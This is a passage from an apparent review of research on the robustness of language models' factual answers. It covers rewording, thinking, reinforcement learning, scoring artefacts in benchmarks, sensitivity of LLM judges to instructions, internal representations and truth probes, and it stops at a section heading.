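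Calderon and colleagues compared success rates under the two versions in 104 statistical tests, one test for each combination of 13 models, thinking on or off, and four pairs of questions (direct and reverse, each as an open question and as multiple choice). After a correction for running so many tests, none of the differences was significant, and they conclude that phrasing did not affect their results.

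This is a finding about overall success rates. It doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same, because gains and losses can cancel out.

The tests could also miss a modest difference in success rates. With this correction, a single difference among 104 would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. If the tests treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, success rates near 75% would have to differ by about five percentage points to reach that threshold.

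The rewording was mild as well. Each question had only one alternative wording, both versions came from the same model, and the names and other details mostly stayed the same. Taking the majority of eight replies also hides small changes in the probability of a correct answer. A fact that a model gets right in seven of eight replies under one wording and five of eight under the other counts as a success both times.

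The result is therefore compatible with that of Faghih and colleagues, who found that rewording SimpleQA questions often changed the grade for GPT-4.1, one of the 13 models in WikiProfile. They used more paraphrases and harder questions, and looked for changes in individual results.

Changing the direction of a question or removing the surrounding text affected success rates. So for frontier models, whether a question is polite or casual probably matters less than which part of the fact it supplies.

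### Recovering facts by thinking

Each WikiProfile question is about a single fact, such as where the band Oasis played their first concert (the Boardwalk club in Manchester). Answering doesn't require a chain of reasoning, yet thinking helped a great deal. Models trained to think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but had not recalled directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

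Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, which narrowed the gap between them to 12.5 points. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving a gap of 2 points.

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make replies more varied, so one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a stored fact, for example by writing about the early Manchester music scene before naming the club. In the third case, the thinking would provide some of the context that the encoding questions provide.

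More varied replies cannot be the main explanation for the models trained to think. With thinking on, these models got nearly all eight replies right on more questions, whereas more variety would have made the replies less uniform.

Choosing between the other two explanations is harder. The much higher recovery rate for encoded facts suggests that thinking helps a model recall what it has stored. But a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues prefer the third explanation, that thinking helps recall, because the questions don't require complex reasoning.

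Thinking had a different effect on Gemma 3, which was instructed to reason step by step but had no special training for it. With thinking, the three larger Gemma models answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. GPT-4.1, which received the same kind of instruction, improved modestly on both measures. The training may explain the difference, but these models also differ in size and in other ways.

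The strongest models could recall 10–20% of facts only with thinking. Thinking on every question would use a lot of computation, but thinking only when needed would require the model to detect that its first answer is unreliable.

### Reinforcement learning and direct recall

Developers can also train a model to recall more facts without written reasoning first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model answered factual questions without written reasoning and was rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers removed every test question about a fact covered in the training questions, so the model could not learn the test answers during training.

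Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%. Fine-tuning the models on correct answers helped much less.

To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the original model, then looked at the questions it had got wrong under greedy decoding. Training fixed only 6–13% of these errors when the right answer had never appeared in the samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16 of them, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65.

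The original model could usually produce the same facts in 256 attempts. After training, it needed only one or two attempts to match what had taken 16 or 32. Training had therefore mostly moved probability towards correct answers that the model could already produce. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model helped only slightly, because voting cannot help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

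The most useful training questions were those whose right answer had never appeared in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. With enough further attempts, the model occasionally produced the right answer, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

This kind of training could also make answers more robust by widening the right answer's lead over the alternatives, but Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test this.

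The method has limits with rare or difficult facts. It brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the three main models initially answered only 4–5% of questions correctly. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) used a different reward, based on whether the names in an answer occur together in a large collection of text. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose by 12.3 points for the most popular quarter of subjects and by 7.0 for the least popular quarter. That training widened the accuracy gap between popular and rare subjects, whereas thinking narrowed it in WikiProfile.

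### Popular errors

Frequency can also strengthen a wrong answer. If a model only weakly associates a basketball player with a small home town, a famous city may be the more probable answer under every wording. The model would then be robustly wrong, as BERT-large was about the maker of Yahoo! Messenger.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. It measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the person or place. Depending on the topic, roughly 40–70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5-turbo were more popular than the right ones.

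The tendency for wrong answers to be more famous than right ones was strongest for basketball players. The typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the typical right one. GPT-3.5-turbo also kept repeating the same cities, so the number of different wrong answers was only 13% of the number of errors. For films, the typical wrong director had pages in fewer languages than the typical right one (5 compared with 21), so a preference for famous names cannot explain most of those errors.

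A second kind of popularity is how often the wrong answer appears alongside the subject. A film's producer may appear in many of the same documents as the film. When GPT-3.5-turbo answered wrongly, it gave more probability to answers that shared more Wikipedia articles with the subject. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for the other measures of popularity. For basketball players it was only 0.04, perhaps because very few articles mention both a player and the city in question. The correlation did not weaken in larger models of the Qwen2.5 family.

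*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated errors based on a real association from errors with no such basis. For the least popular subjects, 5% of Llama-3-8B's answers were correct, 1% were errors based on an association and 94% were errors without one. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The error rate was therefore much lower for the most popular subjects, but 29% of their errors were based on a real association, compared with about 1% for the least popular.

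Neither study reworded its questions. But a wrong answer that the model assigns a high probability is likely to survive small changes in wording, so asking the same question in five ways would make the error look more trustworthy.

Popularity data can help expose these errors. Ni and colleagues combined the model's probability for an answer with the subject's popularity, the answer's popularity, and the number of articles the two share. Across six models, this cut the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254.

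## Prompt formats, scoring and overstated brittleness

A test can make a model look more brittle than it is. If scoring software rejects a right answer because of its form, a prompt that changes only that form can lower the score. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that small changes to layout or instructions could move benchmark scores by tens of percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this effect to scoring, although people who checked the answers by hand found that some had still changed.

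### Early findings

Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitals, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Using larger models or adding worked examples to the prompt did not remove the effect. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so the choice of format could change which model scored higher.

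In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average, but raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

Both studies scored answers by strict rules. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The spreads were even larger when they instead checked whether the reply began with the expected answer. For most tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues required the reply to match the expected text exactly, a rule they call "somewhat strict".

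### How a right answer loses marks

NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, shows how this can happen. Its usual scoring rule counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "50 years", the answer "50 years" scores 1. "Fifty years" shares only one word with it, so it scores 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5. A prompt that leads the model to spell out numbers would halve the model's score on this question, even though the answer is the same.

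For multiple-choice questions, scoring software often compares the probabilities of the options as continuations of the prompt instead of reading the model's reply. One template used by Hua and colleagues includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will give nearly all the probability for its next token to "I". Suppose the software compares only the letters A to D, and C has the highest probability at 0.00003, while A has 0.00002. The software will record C, even if the model was about to write "I have chosen option A".

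Two earlier studies compared this kind of scoring with the answers models wrote. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often favored a different answer from the written one and depended more on the prompt format. In *Look at the Text* (2024), models generally scored higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, when researchers scored the written answers.

Scoring rules can also create false differences between languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a script that reads numerical answers in a multilingual mathematics test. The script treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the script would read a correct answer of "1.000" (one thousand) as 1. The model would then seem to know the answer in English but not in German.

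### Scoring the same answers twice

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. They applied a benchmark's standard scoring rule where it had one, and also gave every answer to a language model acting as a judge. The judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

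The scoring method made a large difference for Gemma-2, an open 9-billion-parameter model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the standard rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so under the worst template the rule probably extracted almost no information from the model's output. The model seems to have answered about equally well under every template.

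The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*K* × (*K*² − 1))

For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the model rankings from different templates was 0.30 under the standard rule and 0.92 with the judge. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 could mean that 40% of template pairs differed by one such swap and the rest agreed completely. Llama 3.1 and Ministral are the pair most likely to have swapped, because their average scores were less than one point apart.

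The table gives the rank correlations for all six benchmarks. The last column, from a separate check in which people marked the answers, shows how often a model's answers to a question were either all correct or all incorrect across the twelve templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, standard rule | Rank correlation, judge | All right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
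| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | No standard rule | 0.81 | 88% |

The standard scoring rule for MATH, a set of competition problems, was as stable as the judge. It simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it can accept a correct answer in several forms. Fixed rules can therefore work well if they allow for different ways of writing the answer.

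Hua and colleagues also tested two models from 2023. Scoring with the judge cut the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56%, so the greater stability is not just due to newer models being better. But Hua and colleagues did not rescore the answers from the earlier studies, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point spread for LLaMA-2-13B came from scoring.

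### Answers that still change

Hua and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but many individual answers still changed when people did the scoring. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 12% of the SimpleQA questions and 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

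Part of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from the models, since Gemma-2 answered the GPQA questions and GPT-4.1-mini answered the SimpleQA ones. Each percentage is also based on only 50 questions, so it is uncertain by roughly 9 to 14 points either way. Even so, correctness changed on 32% of the MATH problems in the human check, although the models' ranking hardly changed.

The 88% for SimpleQA probably overstates how robust the answers are, because the templates didn't change the wording of the questions. Eleven of the twelve only put a sentence in front, such as one asking the model to "showcase your insight", and the twelfth added nothing. Rewording the questions seems to matter more. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, it changed GPT-4.1's grade on 29.7% of the questions, although the comparison is rough because the model and grading were different.

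A check of correctness also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If a prize dates from 1957 and a model answers 1962 under one template and 1964 under another, both answers are wrong and the score stays the same. This may be common on SimpleQA, since even the larger GPT-4.1 correctly answered fewer than half of the questions in Faghih and colleagues' sample.

*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring consistency separately for right and wrong answers, and it treats low consistency as desirable when the model is wrong. That makes sense because a user who asks twice and gets two different dates has reason to doubt both.

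### Unclear instructions

Some apparent brittleness comes from prompts that never state the task. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain only a review followed by a blank, without saying that the answer should be "positive" or "negative". A model may then continue the review. Software that compares the probabilities of the two labels will still pick one of them, even if both are close to zero.

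*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave clear instructions, using ten models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% across the clear ones. Clear instructions mainly made the results more stable, since average accuracy was about 3% higher with them.

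Clear instructions did not always help, and on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, they lowered accuracy for every model. Adding two worked examples per category gave the most consistent improvement, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Pecher and colleagues take this as evidence that the task had been unclear to the models.

### Typing errors and stray characters

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of 2025, and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of perturbation, it measured how far accuracy fell under the worst version. Word-level changes, such as typing errors and missing or merged words, lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points. Stray characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks or line breaks, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by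 21.6 points but Claude's by only 1.9.

Paraphrases lowered scores much less. Claude lost 0.4 points and the open models lost at most 1.2, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal thinking, which may have made it less robust. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

Strict scoring is less likely to explain the effect of typing errors, because an error in a question doesn't change the form the answer should take. However, the models had to reply with a letter, so a reply in another form could still have counted as wrong.

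Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results came from the prompt. Let *p* be the share of prompt versions under which a model answers a question correctly, and let *a* be its overall accuracy. For a single benchmark, their brittleness score is:

brittleness = average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all questions ÷ *a*(1 − *a*)

The score was above 25% for the two commercial models and about 50% for most of the open ones. It measures the prompt's share of the total variance in correctness, which can be much larger than the share of answers that change. Suppose a model answers eight out of ten questions correctly under every version of the prompt and the other two correctly under half the versions. Its accuracy is 90%, so the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The prompt accounts for 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of this, which gives a brittleness score of 56% even though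 eight of the ten answers never changed. An accurate model has little total variance, so a few unstable answers can account for much of it. Each prompt ran only once, so the score also includes random variation between runs.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

A judge that is a language model may also change its verdict when its instructions change. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, argue that this is the question left open by Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each under two wordings of the instructions. One wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct", for example, and another whether it was "accurate". They sent each prompt twice to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself, then calculated:

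effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

A negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did.

| Judge's task | Possible verdicts | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | −4.5 points |
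| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

Much of the effect on summary ratings came from the five-point scale, which allows more ways for a judge's ratings of the same summary to differ. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the effect shrank to −7.4 points. Rewording also affected some judges much more than others. On true-or-false statements, it lowered agreement by 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 11.4 points for Llama 3 8B.

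This measure can make an erratic judge look stable. When Claude Haiku judged the statements through ordinary requests, it always gave the same answer when a request was repeated, and agreement between wordings was 95.6%, so the measured effect of rewording was 4.4 points. When it ran inside agent software, agreement fell to 91% between repeats and 90% between wordings. The measured effect shrank to 1 point, even though the judge had become less reliable. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results with less than 90% agreement between repeats from their main averages.

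#### Judges with a reference answer

The true-or-false task in *JudgeSense* is harder than the one Hua and colleagues set their judge, because it doesn't supply the correct answer. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, come closer to that set-up. Five judge models compared answers with a reference and rated them from 1 to 5, under five wordings of the instructions. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

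kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa across wordings averaged 0.47 over the five judges, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate check that repeated identical prompts, the average was 0.89.

Changing the judge's instructions could also change which model ranked first. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. The ranking never changed on one dialogue test. Each ranking used only 100 answers, so a few verdicts could make models of similar quality swap places.

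A model's verdict is especially unstable when the replies it compares are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge such pairs. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Even with identical instructions, an average of 13.6% of individual verdicts differed from the majority, because the judges sampled their outputs. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

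#### Whether the rescoring result holds

These findings don't overturn the result for Gemma-2. Random errors by the judge would normally add variation between templates, so they cannot easily explain why the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The students' marks also rule out the possibility that the figure was low because the judge accepted almost every answer. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's, with a kappa of 0.92 over all six benchmarks and 0.98 on ARC-Challenge. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge left Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge unchanged at 90.3%.

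The judge's task was also unusually easy on multiple-choice questions, where it only had to check whether the model had chosen the right option. On NarrativeQA, where answers are free phrases, its kappa with the students was only 0.67, about the same as the students' kappa with one another (0.69). Hua and colleagues changed the judge model but did not test paraphrases of its instructions, so their results are less secure for open-ended answers than for multiple choice.

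Combining verdicts from several wordings can make a judge more reliable. Subasic and colleagues compared four ways of doing this. On a test of whether two texts have the same meaning, the average of five ratings correlated at 0.54 with human scores. Accepting a rating only when more than half of the wordings agreed on it gave 0.63, the highest of the four. But that method leaves out items without a majority, which made up 41% of cases across the tests with rating scales. Those are probably the hardest items to judge, so part of the improvement may come from excluding them.

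## How wording changes a model's internal state

Better scoring removes some of the apparent sensitivity to wording, but many answers still change when the prompt is reworded. Those changes must start inside the model, where different wording produces different activations. The size of the shift in activations only partly explains whether the answer changes, because the same shift can change the answer when two candidates are almost equally probable and leave it unchanged when one is much more probable.

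### A limit on how far an answer can move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a mathematical function that they can split at any layer. The activations at that layer are a list of numbers that represents the prompt, and the remaining layers turn this representation into a log probability for each possible next token. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the representations of two wordings of a prompt, and let *f*(*h*) be the log probability of one particular answer given the representation *h*.

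Close to *h*₀, the function behaves almost like a straight slope:

*f*(*h*₁) − *f*(*h*₀) ≈ gradient of *f* at *h*₀ · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

The gradient lists how fast the log probability changes as each number in the representation changes. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change in its number and adds up the results. It also equals the length of the gradient, times the distance between the two representations, times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the shift. A cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, which gives the bound:

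size of the change in log probability ≤ length of the gradient × distance between *h*₀ and *h*₁

For example, if the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the representations are 10 apart, the log probability can change by at most about 0.5, so the answer's probability can rise or fall by a factor of at most about 1.65.

The change reaches this limit only if the shift points exactly along the gradient. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random shift and the gradient is typically about 1 ÷ √3000, or 0.018, so the actual change would be about one-fiftieth of the limit. A small limit therefore guarantees that the probability stays nearly steady, but the probability may also stay nearly steady when the limit is large.

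The guarantee is only approximate, because a slope measured at one point describes a curved function only near that point, and the formula leaves out the terms for curvature. Liu and Chu justify this by assuming that prompts with the same meaning have similar representations, but they also report that these representations are far apart in the later layers. At that distance, the true change could exceed the bound. The method also covers only the next token, so it doesn't describe how a difference grows over a long reply.

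### The lead between competing answers

A model's choice depends on the gap between its two most probable answers:

lead = log probability of the first answer − log probability of the second

Suppose each answer's log probability can change by at most 0.5. In the worst case, the first answer's falls by 0.5 and the second's rises by 0.5, so the first answer's lead shrinks by 1. If the lead was 0.4, it becomes −0.6, and the model's answer changes because the second answer is now 1.8 times as probable as the first. If the lead was 3, it falls to 2, and the model's answer stays the same because the first answer is still about 7 times as probable as the second.

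Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, turns this reasoning into an estimate of how many choices change. Felicio studied compression and other alterations to a model, which also shift its probabilities slightly. If shifts are small, are unrelated to the lead, and go towards the rival as often as away from it, then:

share of choices that change ≈ ½ × density of leads near zero × average size of the shift

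If 10% of a model's answers have leads spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 0.1. An average shift of 0.4 would then change about 2% of the answers, assuming that half the shifts are towards the rival. That assumption held well for compression, where the median share of shifts towards the rival was 50.4% across 372 altered models.

Nobody has shown that the shifts caused by rewording balance out, and results from medical models that interpret images give a reason to doubt it. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined one internal feature, labelled 3818, in such a model. Formal questions such as "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" raised the feature's activation to between 280 and 386, while casual ones such as "Does this show a big heart?" kept it below 50. High activation was associated with a shift from "yes" towards "no", and the change in activation correlated at 0.71 with the change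 in the margin between the two answers. If formality pushes answers in one direction, the shifts don't balance out.

Rewording can also reverse a very large lead. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), "yes" led "no" by 8.75 logits for the question "Is there pleural effusion?", making "yes" about 6,300 times as probable. For "Is pleural fluid present?", which asks about the same condition, "no" led by 0.625. Feature 3818 had an activation of 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. It may not detect formality, since the first question contains the technical word "effusion".

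Many changes still happen because the model gives two answers nearly equal probability. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two possible answers, high entropy means their probabilities are close. In a medical model trained to be more consistent, an item whose answer changed under paraphrase had higher entropy than a stable item about 82% of the time. Setting aside the fifth of the items with the highest entropy cut the share of changed answers from 12.1% to 5.7%. A user could check entropy after asking a question once, without writing any paraphrases.

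### How well the bound fits

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. They compared each model's average bound with its PromptSensiScore, which is the average share of template pairs where the model answers a question correctly with one template and incorrectly with the other. Within each model family, models with higher bounds tended to be more sensitive to the choice of template.

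Liu and Chu call this correlation strong, but they give no coefficient, and each trend rests on two or three models. The Llama 3.2 line has only two points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. The bound was also higher for digits than for the answer letters, but the digits' log probabilities changed less, which suggests that the bound is loose.

#### Do paraphrases move apart?

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier they trained, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. They conclude that language models disperse similar inputs instead of clustering them.

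The two distances are not comparable. For the images, Liu and Chu first scaled every representation to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without this scaling. Activations in language models often grow longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between two prompts even if the angle between them stayed the same.

A measure that ignores scale gives a different result. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared about 2,000 sentences with their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. One pair was "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". The study tested whether sentences with neighbouring representations had paraphrases with neighbouring representations too. On this measure, paraphrases had dissimilar representations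 in the early layers and similar ones in the middle layers, and the similarity fell clearly only in the last layer.

Information about form also persisted. Sentences with the same sequence of word types but unrelated meanings had similar representations in every layer, much as BERT's activations grouped by sentence pattern. The later layers therefore receive the shared meaning along with the differences in form, which could still affect the answer. Acevedo and colleagues tested short sentences, not exam questions inside templates, so their result weakens the claim about dispersal but does not refute it for Liu and Chu's prompts.

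Models seem to be more sensitive to the kinds of change that shift their internal representations further. *TokDrift* (2025) altered the spacing and other surface details of computer code without changing what the code did. For most changes, the representations in the middle layers were similar before and after. They were much less similar for two spacing changes, which were among those the models were most sensitive to.

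#### Replacing one prompt's representation with another's

To test whether distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran a model on one prompt, replaced the prompt's representation at a chosen layer with that of a second prompt, and let the remaining layers finish. They compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the answer's log probability differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the representation a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 when they did so halfway through, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. The other models showed the same pattern.

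This confirms that wording affects the answer through the replaced activations, but that was almost certain, because the model computes its answer from them. A more informative test would shorten the distance between two prompts' activations by the same amount in different directions, to show whether distance itself matters or only the small part of the shift that points along the gradient.

### Which rewordings move the representation most

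Liu and Chu ranked kinds of rewording by how far they moved the model's internal representation, which indicates potential risk but doesn't measure how often answers changed. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. A typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the tokens unchanged. The ranking is consistent with *Brittlebench*, where typing errors reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

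Moving an instruction from the end of the prompt to the beginning changed the model's representation more than adding or removing a word near the end. It is unclear whether such changes in position matter more than synonyms, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on this point. The effect of a synonym's position varied between models. In the smaller Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 models, a synonym in the second half of the template changed the representation more than one in the first half, but in Qwen1.5-4B a synonym in the first half changed it more.

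In nine of the 11 models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the choice of question did. This does not necessarily mean that the models respond more to wording than to content. Some of the 12 templates never ask for a letter, so a model may begin its reply with something else, which lowers the score of every letter. If a template lowers the scores of all four options equally, it can have a large effect on those scores without changing one option's lead over the others.

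### Truth probes on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether true and false statements stay separable in a model's activations after superficial changes to the text.

They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four sets of statements or question-and-answer pairs. They added typing errors, inserted punctuation as often as every five characters, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*, negated statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. One probe was linear, and another was a small neural network. A third method, P(True), asked the model itself whether a statement was (A) correct or (B) incorrect and compared the probabilities of the two letters:

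P(True) = probability of A ÷ (probability of A + probability of B)

Haller and colleagues measured separation with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

They trained new probes on each altered set. If an old probe fails on altered text, the information may still be present in a different form. If a newly trained probe also fails, the information has become harder to find, at least in the activations the probe uses.

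#### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

To compare such different changes on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *N*) × sum of the log probabilities of the tokens)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one-eighth, the text's perplexity is 8. Text unlike the training data should receive lower probabilities and therefore have higher perplexity. For OLMo, whose training text is public, statements tended to have lower perplexity when their six-token sequences appeared more often in that text (a correlation of −0.69).

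In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods gave an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements about cities, animals and similar topics. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slope of this decline for the neural-network probe.

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
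| OLMo-2, 7 billion | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor. The slopes are therefore useful for comparison but not as measures of how much accuracy was lost. The decline was also less widespread than the paper's summary suggests, since neither Gemma model showed one on MMLU.

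A flat slope doesn't necessarily mean that a model is robust. If a probe's AUC starts near 0.5, which is chance level, it has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, with an initial AUC of 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. The linear probe's slopes for Gemma were almost exactly zero on most sets, which might mean that this probe never worked on Gemma.

In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity predicted fairly well how much typing errors, punctuation and unusual word order lowered AUC, but it did not predict the drop from translation. Translated statements had about the same perplexity as the originals but a much lower AUC. Errors by the translation program may have contributed. Negation did not change perplexity or the AUC of the two internal probes, but it lowered the AUC of P(True). Apparently, the activations still contained information about whether the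 statement was true, but the model used it less well when judging the negated statement.

#### The steep decline in the largest model

The result for Llama 3.1 70B is surprising, because larger models usually give more consistent answers. P(True) showed no such collapse. On simple statements, its slope was −0.71 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, −0.64 for the 8-billion and −0.37 for the 70-billion. On MMLU, the slopes were −1.76, −1.95 and −0.92, in the same order. On the other two sets, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models differed little. The largest model's output was slightly more robust overall.

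The choice of layers may explain the conflict. Haller and colleagues probed layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the last layer and the eighth from last. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, these span the second half. The 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, so they tested nothing between layer 28 and the eighth from last. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the best layers for extracting information about correct answers were 56–70% of the way through five smaller models. In an 80-layer model, that would be roughly layers 45 to 56.

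The tested layers contained the information for unaltered statements, with an AUC of 0.98. But Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If a larger model needs more layers to process a garbled statement, a probe at an early layer would miss the result.

The slope also depends on how much perplexity changes. If typing errors raise perplexity by fewer units in a large model than in a small one, the same fall in AUC will give the large model a steeper slope.

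#### Correct answers and familiar topics

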